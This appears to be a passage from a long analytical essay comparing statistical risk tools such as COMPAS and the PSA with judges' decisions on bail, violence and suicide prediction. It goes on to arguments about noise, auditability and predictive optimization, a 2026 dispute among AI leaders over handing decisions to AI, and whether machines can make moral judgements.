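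This argument shows that the best possible use of recorded facts is statistical, but the formula a county actually buys may be far from the best one. It may use too few facts or too many, or be out of date because the people it scores have changed. Recht notes that medical risk scores can stay the same for decades although they lose their value within years. Meehl also limited his claim to cases where the professional has the same information as the formula, and a judge at a hearing may have more.

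Some newer experiments compare predictive systems with untrained people. For *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) recruited people online and gave them short descriptions of defendants from Broward County. The participants' pooled predictions of whether each defendant would reoffend within two years were right about 67 per cent of the time, compared with about 65 per cent for COMPAS. *Psychological AI* contrasts these short descriptions with the more than 130 variables that COMPAS uses. The result weakens the case for COMPAS, but it could mean either that people predict reoffending well or that COMPAS predicts it poorly.

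Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. But algorithms beat people in all three of the other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants were not told straight after each answer whether they had been right. Algorithms also did better when the descriptions contained more risk factors. Real judges resemble the participants without feedback, since they may hear about a new arrest months later or not at all. The original tie therefore seems to have depended on conditions that were unusually helpful to people. However, participants in both papers made their forecasts from written descriptions, and a judge who has spoken to the defendant has a different task.

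### What a jailed defendant would have done

Courts also lack the full set of outcomes that Meehl's method needs. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and jails 30, and police arrest 14 of the 70 again. A computer program would have released 10 of the 30 whom the judge jailed. Nobody knows whether those 10 would have been arrested again, because they were in jail. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision under study determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

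An analyst could assume that the 10 jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. But if the judge jailed them for a reason missing from the records, such as a threat a defendant made in the courtroom, the assumption makes the program look better than it is. If the judge jailed them out of prejudice, the assumption may be about right. The analyst cannot tell from the records alone which reason applied. The problem also affects how programs learn, because outcomes are known mostly for people whom judges considered safe enough to release.

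In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues tried to get round this problem using bail records from New York. Judges differ in strictness, but courts assign cases to them almost at random, so each judge sees similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80 of 100. The program picks the 10 it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 90, and the study counts them as jailed. That leaves 80 released defendants, as many as the strict judge released, and court records show what all 80 did. If fewer of them got into trouble than among the strict judge's 80, the program chose the extra 10 to jail better than the strict judge did.

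Researchers estimated that a program could have cut the jail population by about 40 per cent with no rise in crime, or cut crime by up to about a quarter while jailing the same number of people. Technotrends' *Reducing Crime with AI*, a business commentator's summary of the research, gives the same 40 per cent figure and adds that the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail could also fall.

These gains are larger than any in the older studies, but they come from a simulation. Comparing strict and lenient judges can test whom else to jail, but not what would happen if the program released people whom even the most lenient judge jailed. Cutting the jail population by 40 per cent means releasing many people whom judges jailed, and for them the estimate has to rely on what similar defendants did. The program also predicted only one outcome, whereas judges may care about how serious a new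 crime would be or about racial inequity, so a judge who seems to predict badly may be pursuing a different aim.

### Two trials with working judges

A randomised trial deals with part of the selective labels problem. In September 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues published an analysis of 1,891 first arrests from the Dane County trial. The judge saw the PSA scores and a recommendation in about half of these cases. They counted a decision as wrong if the judge set cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested for a new crime without it, or released someone whom police then arrested for a new crime.

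Researchers can measure the effect of the printout without seeing what the people given bail would have done if sent home. Because chance decided which cases came with a printout, the share of people who would have stayed out of trouble if sent home is about the same in both halves. Each of those people is either sent home or given needless bail, so if the printout lowers the share who are sent home and stay out of trouble by two points, it must raise needless bail by about two points. The records already show the crimes committed by people who were sent home.

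The printout raised the judge's agreement with the recommendation by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2 points). The counts show that the judge's decisions shifted in both directions.

| Cases in which the judge set cash bail | PSA recommended release | PSA recommended cash bail | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the printout | 89 of 599 (15%) | 149 of 344 (43%) | 238 of 943 (25%) |
| With the printout | 70 of 613 (11%) | 173 of 335 (52%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

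The judge with the printout set bail more often when the PSA recommended it and less often when it did not, so the overall bail rate hardly changed. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in the total error rate, in missed crimes or in needless bail, and their estimates were fairly precise. The judge's overrides of the recommendation were not reliably correct either. Imai and colleagues had earlier found that the printout had little effect on what arrestees went on to do.

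No defendant in the trial had a decision made by the PSA alone, so its performance without a judge has to be estimated. In 357 cases the judge released someone for whom the PSA recommended bail, and the records show whether the release went badly. In 159 cases the judge set bail where the PSA recommended release, so the outcome without bail is unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated the best and worst results the PSA could have had in those 159 cases, which gives a range. Even with this uncertainty, using the PSA alone would have led to clearly more needless bail than the judge imposed, while there was generally no clear difference in missed crimes.

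Whether this makes the PSA worse overall depends partly on the weights from the previous section. For new crimes, the judge was clearly better if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed crime, and below that the result was unclear. The PSA was not clearly better at any ratio tested, from one hundredth to one hundred. For people who think a missed offender is several times worse than a false alarm, as in the estimates Chouldechova cites, the trial does not show which is better. At equal weights, the clearest difference was among non-white arrestees, for whom the PSA alone had a significantly higher total error rate. An earlier version by Ben-Michael and colleagues also reports significantly higher total error rates for the PSA alone in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes.

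They also gave Llama 3, an open language model, the nine facts that the PSA uses and asked it whether to impose cash bail. In every group they examined, it recommended needless bail more often than the judge imposed it, without clearly reducing missed crimes. Nobody had trained it on bail outcomes, and much stronger models have since appeared, so the test is a poor guide to what a language model could do now. It does suggest that a general model given only these facts may be harsher than a judge.

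The best combination Ben-Michael and colleagues could find was to show the judge the PSA only when both of the six-point scores were relatively high and the violence flag was present. That would have cut the total error rate by one percentage point. The results are interim, covering about 40 per cent of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method. They also judge each decision only by what would have happened on release, without considering whether bail would have prevented anything.

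In Utah, the relation between judge and score was reversed. *Triage Score* covers 9,855 first-arrest cases. The judges worked from paper files that held the charges, an officer's account of the arrest in a paragraph or two, and any criminal history the judge looked up. The next table compares the two trials, using shares of all cases.

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the printout** | | |
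| Judge harsher than the PSA | 9.4% | 52.7% |
| Judge more lenient than the PSA | 20.7% | 5.0% |
| **With the printout** | | |
| Judge harsher than the PSA | 7.4% | 46.1% |
| Judge more lenient than the PSA | 17.1% | 5.6% |

In more than half of the Utah cases without a PSA printout, the judge set cash bail even though the PSA recommended release. Judges released 18.3 per cent of defendants without the printout and 23.6 per cent with it. In Dane County, the printout barely changed the overall rate of bail, so the tool's effect on bail rates varied by court.

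Each county has its own table of recommendations for the PSA, and judges differ in their habits, so the PSA's harshness in Dane County partly reflects where the county set its thresholds. With the same predictions, a more lenient table might have led to less needless bail there but more missed crimes.

In the Utah records, the score and the judges also each seem to detect some risk that the other misses. Among defendants released by judges who had not seen the score, 9.8 per cent of those the PSA would have released had a new arrest or citation within two years, compared with 17.4 per cent of the rest. Among defendants the PSA would have released, the rate was 9.8 per cent for those the judges released and 14.0 per cent for those given cash bail. The judges may have spotted danger that the score missed. But jail may also have made some of those given cash bail more likely to offend, and people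 can't be arrested on the street while in jail, so the raw rates can't show who predicted better.

### Violence and suicide

Courts, prisons and psychiatric hospitals have used structured tools to predict violence for decades. A review by Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012) in the British Medical Journal pooled 73 samples with nearly 25,000 people. Typically, 41 per cent of the people whom the tools flagged for violence went on to offend violently, and 91 per cent of those not flagged did not. The tools are therefore more useful for finding people who can safely be released than for deciding whom to detain. The review did not test whether clinicians would have predicted violence better.

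Researchers often report a different measure, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who became violent had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Methods in Personalized Aggression Risk Prediction*, a review of work on psychiatric wards, found AUCs from 0.61 to 0.87, with no type of model consistently performing best. Because AUC does not depend on the base rate, a tool can have a high AUC on a ward where violence is rare and still be wrong about most of the patients it flags.

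Some of the best results come from small samples or easy tests. *Predicting criminal and violent outcomes in psychiatry* describes a study by Linaker and colleagues that predicted violence from six signs in patients' records from the previous 24 hours. The model identified 81.3 per cent of the violent cases with no false alarms, but the records included only 48 violent acts, by 32 patients. Another study, of 370 patients with schizophrenia, reported 76.4 per cent accuracy but did not test the model on patients from elsewhere.

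Predictive models often do worse at sites other than the one where they were trained. Menger and colleagues trained a model on doctors' and nurses' notes, and it predicted violent incidents with an AUC of 0.788. HealthExec's *Machine learning can flag violent patients before they strike* reports that the AUCs fell to 0.722 and 0.643 when they applied models from one site to the notes of another. Staff in different hospitals write about patients in different ways, and a model can treat these differences in writing as differences between patients. A hospital that buys such a model cannot assume it will work as well as it did for its developers.

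Suicide is even harder to predict. Large et al., in *Meta-analysis of longitudinal cohort studies of suicide risk assessment among psychiatric patients*, found that the odds of suicide were 4.84 times as high among patients in the high-risk category as among lower-risk patients, and that prediction had not improved over time. If 2 in 1,000 lower-risk patients died by suicide, about 10 in 1,000 high-risk patients would, and the other 990 would not.

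Clinicians' forecasts have weaknesses too. Psychiatric News (2024) reported on a study of 7,424 patients' records by Christoffer Dharma and colleagues at the University of Toronto. Staff were more likely to rate patients as high risk for violence or aggression if the patients had a severe mental illness or had arrived with the police. Some of these patients may have been more dangerous, but others may have arrived with the police because of where they live or how poor they are. A model fitted to staff ratings would learn the same pattern.

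Predictive systems and human judgement may work better together than either does alone. The Becker's Behavioral Health article *Machine learning models boost clinicians’ ability to predict suicide risk, study finds* describes a study of 89,957 patients at 12 hospitals around Boston, in which machine learning improved on the predictions that clinicians made with structured assessments. The study supports adding a model to clinical assessment, but did not test what would happen if clinicians stopped assessing patients.

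### Forecasting the news and forecasting a person

Language models have recently caught up with expert human forecasters on public questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026 on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was just as small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

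A tie with the best human forecasters on public events doesn't show that a system can foresee a defendant's conduct as well as the best humans can, because the two tasks rely on different information. A question about an election or a central bank comes with news reports, past cases and other people's forecasts, and anyone can check the answer later. A bail file may contain nine facts and a paragraph from a police officer. What the defendant does next may depend on a job offer from a cousin that nobody has written down and that may not have been made yet.

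Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from a research project that had followed them for decades to study why life outcomes are hard to predict. They note that both experts and algorithms can be surprisingly inaccurate at predicting these outcomes, despite advances in AI. If much of what decides a life is missing from the data, a more capable forecaster using the same data will be little more accurate.

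A tie with professionals also doesn't show how accurate either side is, since both could be forecasting poorly. But judges are not professional forecasters and rarely get the steady feedback that forecasters do, so a current language model might beat a judge working from the same paper file. The Llama 3 test is too old to rule this out, and a tie on Metaculus is not enough to establish it. To find out, a court would need to test current models on actual bail files.

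### Why the results differ, and where they leave each setting

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different systems with different people. In New York, Kleinberg and colleagues fitted a program to the records of the courts it would serve. The PSA instead scores defendants on nine inputs, using the same points in Utah as in Wisconsin. It is easy to explain to a defendant, but it cannot adapt to local conditions. A poor result for the PSA is therefore only weak evidence against better predictive systems, and the New York estimate is no reason for a county to expect the same gains from the PSA.

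The conditions under which people decide vary as much. In Dane County the judge saw defendants at a hearing, while the Utah judges had only paperwork. A hearing gives a judge a chance to notice a decisive fact that the program lacks, but also more chances to be misled by someone's manner. If a judge has little more information than the program, Meehl's conditions nearly hold and the old studies are a better guide. A formula is therefore most promising for hurried decisions without a hearing, like the ones Kentucky judges make by telephone. No trial has yet shown that a formula deciding alone would do better there.

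For bail, the evidence supports testing a score fitted to a county's own cases, but not handing decisions to the PSA. In hospitals and prisons, structured tools can usefully sort people into higher and lower risk of violence, especially when staff base the score on recent behaviour and the institution checks the tool on its own patients. But typically more than half of the people flagged for violence do not go on to commit any, so a flag is a better reason to look more closely at someone than to lock them up. For suicide, risk categories predict too poorly to determine what happens to a patient.

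## What is the case for letting prediction decide?

No trial has yet shown that a formula deciding alone does better than a judge. The argument for replacement concerns what an institution should do if it has such a formula, and a county could probably build a better formula than the PSA. The argument has four premises.

1. Institutions ought to prevent serious harm when they can do so at a reasonable cost.
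2. An institution has to decide something in every case. Releasing a defendant is a decision, and so is closing a report about a child.
3. People make these decisions inconsistently and with bias, so they let some harms happen and burden some people for no good reason.
4. When one way of deciding leads to fewer and less serious errors than another, the institution should use it.

Therefore, if a predictive rule produces fewer and less serious errors than officials do, the institution should follow the rule. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, quoted by Thought Economics, thinks that if an algorithm reduces the noise and bias of a human decision-maker when lives are at stake, the moral case for using it "starts to look really strong".

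### Noise

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise.’*, distinguish two kinds of error. Bias is the average of people's errors, and noise is how much the errors vary. Suppose that the right sentence for a crime is 5 years, and that half the judges in a courthouse would give 3 years and the other half 7. The court has no bias, because the average is exactly right, but every defendant gets the wrong sentence. A standard measure of total error is

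mean squared error = bias² + noise²,

where noise is the standard deviation of the errors. For this court the total is 0 + 2² = 4. A rule that gave everyone 6 years would have a bias of 1 and no noise, for a total of 1. A rule that gave everyone 8 years would score 9, which is worse than the judges. Removing noise therefore helps only if the rule does not add more bias than it saves in noise.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein cite a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 hypothetical cases. The mean sentence was 7 years, and the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by more than 3.5 years on average. According to a University of Chicago podcast, the judges were unanimous on prison in only 3 of the 16 cases. In one case the average term was 8.5 years and the harshest was life.

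Judges may not think hard about a short description of an imaginary crime. Andrzej Uhl, a criminologist at the University of Cambridge, calls such answers "cheap talk". For *Noise in judicial decision‐making* (2025), he and Justin Pickett used a better test, an exam for early-career judges in Poland. Several hundred candidates chose sentences after studying the same detailed file. They had 390 minutes, and their careers depended on the result. For one offender, 54 per cent chose a suspended prison sentence, 30 per cent community service, 9 per cent immediate prison and 5 per cent a fine. For one theft, some candidates would have imposed a fine worth six Big Macs and others four months in prison. Experienced judges might agree more than these candidates did.

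Real prison sentences also vary from judge to judge. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* compares the median prison sentences of judges in the same courthouse. In 88 of 159 courthouses, the harshest judge's median was more than a year longer than the most lenient judge's, and in five, including Tampa and Philadelphia, the gap was more than five years. Some of this may reflect differences in the cases each judge received. A courthouse with many judges will also tend to have a wider gap between its extremes, even if its judges typically differ no more than judges elsewhere.

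A single judge can also be inconsistent. Kahneman and colleagues write that mood, fatigue and even the weather have small but detectable effects on sentences. Psyche's *A lawyer’s view of irrelevant influences in the courtroom* describes American asylum judges who seemed to expect a good claim after a bad one, so an applicant's outcome depended partly on the previous applicant's.

The most famous example is much less secure, and the third premise is safer without it. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso examined 1,112 parole rulings by eight Israeli judges. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65 per cent at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65 per cent after a food break. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of cases was not random, since prisoners without lawyers,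 who succeed less often, tended to come last. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner used simulations to show that much of the drop could appear without hunger or fatigue if favourable rulings take longer and judges avoid starting a long case just before a break.

Variation between judges is not always error, because two judges may give different sentences when they disagree about what punishment is for. The formula for total error assumes that there is a right answer. Forecasts have one, because a released defendant either is or is not arrested again, but the evidence on noise is mostly about sentencing. For bail, the best evidence of bias comes from the New York records that Kleinberg and colleagues used. In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023), Sunstein attributes the judges' poor results with the riskiest defendants to "Current Offense Bias", the tendency to give too much weight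 to the present charge. It leads judges to underestimate the risk from a dangerous person arrested for something minor and to overestimate the risk from a safe person facing a serious charge.

Even when judges disagree reasonably, a defendant who happens to draw the strict one is worse off. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, argues that algorithms prevent this kind of unequal treatment because they eliminate noise, the unwanted variation in judgements. But any fixed rule does the same. For example, a statute that forbids cash bail for all misdemeanours is as consistent as a risk score, without predicting anything about anyone. Noise is therefore an argument for rules in general, and a defender of prediction must also show that a predictive rule is better than a simple one.

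### What an auditor can check

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that a predictive rule is easier to check for discrimination than a judge. A judge who discriminates may lie about it or be unaware of it. An auditor can run a program on the same case as many times as they like, changing only the defendant's race, but can't repeat the case with the same judge, who would remember it.

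One argument for letting prediction decide depends on separating two programs. A "trainer" searches past records for the rule that best predicts a chosen outcome, and a "screener" applies that rule to each new person. Suppose a screener flags 30 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another. To find out why, an auditor can change one fact about a defendant and see whether the score moves. The auditor can also check which outcome the trainer predicted, which facts it was allowed to use and whose records it learned from, and can retrain it with different choices. If the gap remains after every reasonable change, it probably reflects differences that existed before anyone built the system, such as unequal schooling.

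A predictive system can be less biased when its training data includes race. Suppose that teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race. With data on race, the system can learn that those students do better at college than their letters suggest, and correct for it. Without that data, it will repeat the teachers' bias.

Kleinberg and colleagues make their case conditional on a law requiring institutions to store every component of the system, including its training data, and open it to inspection. Without such a law, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. COMPAS, whose formula is secret, is not open to inspection in this way. Auditability is therefore a good reason to prefer a rule to a judge only if the rule is published and well documented.

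### Why not leave people the last word?

Defenders of replacement can argue that letting an official override the rule when it seems wrong may add more errors than it corrects. Suppose a rule chooses between two options in 100 cases and gets 25 wrong, and an official overrides it in 20. Because there are only two options, each override either corrects an error or creates one. If the official picks the 20 cases no better than chance, the overrides will on average correct 5 errors and create 15, raising the total from 25 to 35. Overrides reduce errors only if the rule is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases, which is more than twice its usual error rate.

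Even if one kind of error counts for more than the other, an official still needs to know something that the score leaves out to justify overriding the rule. If a missed harm is four times as bad as a needless burden, an official who imposes bail against the rule's advice needs to be right only one time in five. But a rule built on those weights already imposes bail on everyone it scores above 20 per cent.

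Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, cites research in which 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm's predictions when they overrode it, apparently by using information it lacked. An institution could record every override and let only such judges depart from the rule, as Meehl's advice about counting exceptions suggests. It would be slow to learn which judges those are, because nobody observes what detained people would have done if released. Overrides also make the process harder to audit and bring back noise, since judges differ in which recommendations they reject. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the institution can at least see where each override happened.

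The arithmetic counts only errors of prediction, however. Narayanan points out that judges often override a score for moral reasons that the designers did not take into account, such as a young defendant's lower culpability. A judge who releases a 19-year-old for this reason may fully agree with the forecast. Counting the release as an error if the 19-year-old is arrested again assumes that only the forecast mattered. Narayanan also describes officials who alter the facts they enter so that the system gives a result they consider just. If an institution forbids overrides, officials may still use their discretion, but in ways that nobody records.

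### Against predictive optimization

*Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, is the most systematic critique of this use of prediction. "Predictive optimization" is their term for systems that use machine learning to predict people's future outcomes and base decisions about them on those predictions. They went through 387 news reports, papers and other sources, found 47 possible examples, and chose eight with serious consequences, including COMPAS, Facebook's suicide prediction and a child-protection tool used in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They tested seven objections against each of the eight.

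| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Higher bail, set because of a predicted offence, can make an offence more likely |
| The recorded outcome differs from the one people care about | Hospital software predicted costs in place of illness |
| The training data differ from the place of use | Courts across the country use a tool built on a small sample of defendants in Ohio |
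| Social outcomes are hard to predict | People with little or no expertise matched COMPAS |
| Technical fixes cannot remove unequal performance between groups | Oregon withdrew a child-protection tool after criticism of racial bias in Allegheny County's |
| Proper rights of appeal use up the savings | Defendants could not correct wrong criminal records that COMPAS relied on |
| People adapt to the measure | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have rewarded patients whose kidneys failed earlier |

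Wang and colleagues conclude that every objection applies to every system. In 34 of the 56 combinations of system and objection, though, they rely on research about a similar system or on their own analysis, partly, they say, because developers are secretive. They do so for all seven objections to the life-insurance tool they examined.

Even a tool with a large training set can be inaccurate when it is used on a population that differs from the one it was trained on. In some places that use the PSA, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the records used to build it. With the test in the earlier example of a rare harm, about 30 per cent of flagged people would do harm if 5 per cent of defendants are dangerous, but only about 4 per cent would if 0.5 per cent are. A court that ignores this difference and detains everyone flagged will jail far too many people. Hospitals had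 a similar problem with a sepsis tool that the company Epic released in 2017. Epic claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but an outside study in 2021 measured 0.63, and the company later stopped selling this one-size-fits-all version.

A county can correct for a lower base rate by refitting the rule to its own cases. This works well for common outcomes such as missed hearings. But a county with 1,000 defendants a year and a 0.5 per cent rate of violent rearrest has only about five violent cases a year to learn from, so for the most serious harms it must use data from elsewhere.

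Contestability means that a person can find out why a decision went against them, correct mistakes in the data and get a review. In the Netherlands, officials used a system that wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud. Wang and colleagues report that many of the decisions rested on incorrect data and that parents had no recourse. The prime minister and his cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. The system looked for fraud in existing claims, so it is not a pure case of prediction, but a person wrongly flagged as dangerous is in the same position. Appeals need staff, who cost money that the system was supposed to save. Narayanan describes vendors who sell full automation and, when errors come to light, point to fine print that requires a human to make the final decision.

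This objection counts more against replacing human judgement to save money than against replacing it to reduce errors, because an institution trying to reduce errors could spend the savings on appeals. Its strength also depends on the tool, since a defendant can at least check the facts behind a PSA score against his own record.

A score is easiest to game when it depends on what people say about themselves. The COMPAS questionnaire asks defendants whether they agree that some people must be "treated roughly or beaten up" to send a message, and anyone who knows the purpose of the question can guess which answer lowers their score. Wang and colleagues also imagine a state that grants driving licences to teenagers by predicted accident risk. In their example, families move to wealthier neighbourhoods to improve the score, which makes the roads no safer.

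The PSA would be much harder for defendants to game because it relies on age and court records. A defendant who attends every hearing to keep his score low is doing what the court wants. Police and prosecutors have more influence over the inputs, since a pending charge alone adds three points to the score that predicts a new arrest.

Wang and colleagues conclude that these systems are illegitimate by default. By this they mean that developers and institutions must justify a system before using it, by answering 27 questions about the seven objections, and that critics should not have to prove harm afterwards. Some systems are still acceptable, such as one that a travel agency uses to predict who wants a holiday, because little depends on it. At a minimum, a system has to be as accurate, fair and efficient as its sellers promise. The standard rises when the consequences are severe, when people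 have no alternative and when the system imposes a burden.

### Compared with what?

Defenders reply that no method of deciding would pass such a test. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) write that public officials should ask "what will work better: human algorithms or digital ones", meaning human decision-making or computer programs. They recommend deciding case by case and adopting a program only where it demonstrably improves on current practice.

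Several of the seven objections also apply to judges. Judges cannot foresee spur-of-the-moment crimes either, and a judge who moves from a violent city to a quiet county may keep expecting violence. The conflict between standards of fairness is mathematical, so it affects anyone who sorts people from groups with different base rates. But judges have an advantage on two points, at least when there is a hearing. They can listen to objections, and they do not have to treat an arrest as equivalent to a crime.

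A rule also repeats its errors wherever it is used. A defendant who meets a harsh judge may do better on appeal or in another county, but if a rule used in 300 places has a flaw, the same kind of defendant loses in all of them. However, one correction to the rule fixes the flaw everywhere at once, which isn't possible with the errors of 300 judges.

The reply is weaker when its defenders treat today's officials as the only alternative to prediction. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy and arbitrary, but they list other replacements. Legislators can write eligibility rules in open debate. Institutions can hold a lottery among qualified applicants for scarce places, though Wang and colleagues doubt that lotteries suit bail. Courts can help people get to their hearings instead of jailing those who seem likely to miss them. Comparing predictions with officials' decisions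 also doesn't settle whether anyone should be detained on a forecast. Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked survey respondents to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. Narayanan reports their conclusion that no existing risk tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify detention. If they are right, a rule that jails fewer people than judges do may still jail too many.

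The evidence required for a rule should therefore depend on what the rule does. Before a rule may lock people up, its sponsors should have to show that it does better than both judges and simpler policies. A rule that can only release people, like Kentucky's for minor charges, imposes no burden on the defendant, and its main risk is to possible victims. Sponsors of such a rule can reasonably ask to test it on weaker evidence.

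### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly about a much broader version of this question. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that many people at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity should hand some decisions to AI systems far more intelligent than people. This view extends the fourth premise well beyond the courts, holding that once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over those decisions becomes irrational or even unethical. Its supporters argue, for example, that people should drive much less if self-driving cars are statistically safer than human drivers.

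Rival leaders objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have "agency over the future". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the day the report appeared. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces his post, in which he compares government by AI to autocracy. He writes that people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, even if autocrats decided better and faster.

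Castro (2026), in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei also distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He rejects AI governing society but has mixed views on AI completing such tasks. An Axios spokesperson told Newsweek that the outlet stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* notes that he did not address his earlier remarks, including a February statement that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's writing can reasonably be read as supporting a handover.

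The distinction does not settle where bail belongs, because deciding whether to release one defendant is a limited task but also exercises state power over a person who has not agreed to it. A rule that decides every such case in a state sets policy. The comparison with cars is weak here too. Crashes can be seen whoever is driving, and almost everyone agrees that they are bad. But nobody can see what a jailed defendant would have done if released, and people disagree about how bad it is to jail someone needlessly.

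Mills also reports Amodei's view that people will often "want to stay in charge", including of decisions that AI would make better. Anyone who thinks people should stay in charge of any such decisions has to reject the fourth premise as a general rule and give a reason other than accuracy.

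## Can a machine make the moral judgement itself?

One possible reason for keeping people in charge is that only people can make moral judgements. A risk score leaves these judgements to designers and officials, but an institution could use a system that weighed the score against everything else that mattered in the case and gave a verdict. Some philosophers argue that no computer could do this weighing. Others think a computer might be able to do it but that people should not let it.

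### Applying a rule

Suppose a care home locks its garden door at nine every night, because a resident with dementia once wandered out and broke a hip. At eleven one night, a man whose wife died that week is pacing the corridor in tears. He asks to sit on the bench where the two of them used to sit. The carer asks a colleague to watch the other rooms, unlocks the door and sits outside with him for ten minutes. She thinks the rule is good, and she was probably right to break it.

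Aristotle would have said that she showed practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for and to act on it. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says this ability comes from experience of particular cases, so a young person can be good at geometry without being wise. He also points out that laws have to be general, and that when one gives a bad result in an unusual case, someone should correct it by doing what the lawmaker would have done if present. The manager who wrote the rule about the door might well have opened it too.

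The manager could add an exception for residents in serious distress, if a member of staff stays with them. The carer would still have to tell whether the man was in serious distress or just restless, as he is most evenings. A further rule for telling these apart would contain its own terms, which she would also have to apply. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant uses this regress to argue that the ability to apply rules cannot itself consist of more rules. He calls it a talent that people can practise but nobody can teach, and says that a doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still apply them badly.

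Hannah Arendt, a twentieth-century political theorist, drew on Kant's later work to describe how people judge a particular case when they have no general rule for it. Her hardest examples came from Nazi Germany, where accepted standards had collapsed and people who refused to take part in crimes had only their own judgement to rely on. She thought people judge well by imagining how a matter looks to others. The carer might imagine how the decision looks to the man, to the daughter whom the home would phone if he fell, and to the colleague left alone on the corridor.

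Computers seem to avoid Kant's regress, because their instructions leave nothing to interpret. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2024), an article on autonomous weapons, gives the example "If the value is 1, write 0 and move the tape right". Anyone who understands this command knows how to apply it. The rule about the door is nearly as concrete, and a timer on the lock could enforce it. Schieman contrasts such commands with abstract rules, such as the rule that people should always treat others with respect, which covers countless situations without describing any of them.

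*Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021), which draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, argues that better wording cannot solve the problem. Every moral rule can be interpreted in a way that people would find repugnant, and they reject that interpretation by relying on values the rule doesn't state. Programming the lock with "do no harm" would not help, because the man might come to harm in the garden or in the corridor.

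This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to write moral rules into a machine. But people face the same regress and somehow stop it, so it doesn't show that machines cannot judge. If something in the carer's brain lets her recognise serious distress without consulting another rule, Kant's argument gives no reason to think a computer couldn't do the same.

### The argument from uncodifiability

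Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) that computers cannot make moral judgements. They write about weapons that choose their own targets, but their reasoning would apply equally to a computer that decides bail. The philosopher John Danaher sets out the argument on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2015), in roughly this form.

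1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgement.

An argument for banning the weapons also needs the premise that anyone who decides to kill in war must be capable of moral judgement. An argument for banning computers from deciding bail would need a similar premise about decisions to jail people.

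Purves and colleagues treat the first premise as fairly obvious, since programmers give computers step-by-step instructions. They support the second with the work of several moral philosophers. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code was, "cases would inevitably turn up" in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further, arguing that moral judgement does not rely on general principles at all, because the same fact can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another. The bench's connection with the man's wife was a reason to let him sit there, but it would have been a reason to keep him indoors if he had forgotten her death and meant to wait for her all night. Even John Stuart Mill, who thought that morality had a single basic principle, accepted that rules of conduct need exceptions.

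The first premise is the weak point because "codifiable" can mean two things. McDowell's argument is about codes that a person could write down and apply mechanically. To show that computers cannot judge, Purves and colleagues need the much stronger claim that no program could reach sound moral verdicts. Nobody can write down a complete set of rules for recognising a face, yet programs recognise faces. Likewise, a computer could be capable of moral judgement even if nobody can write down the rules for it.

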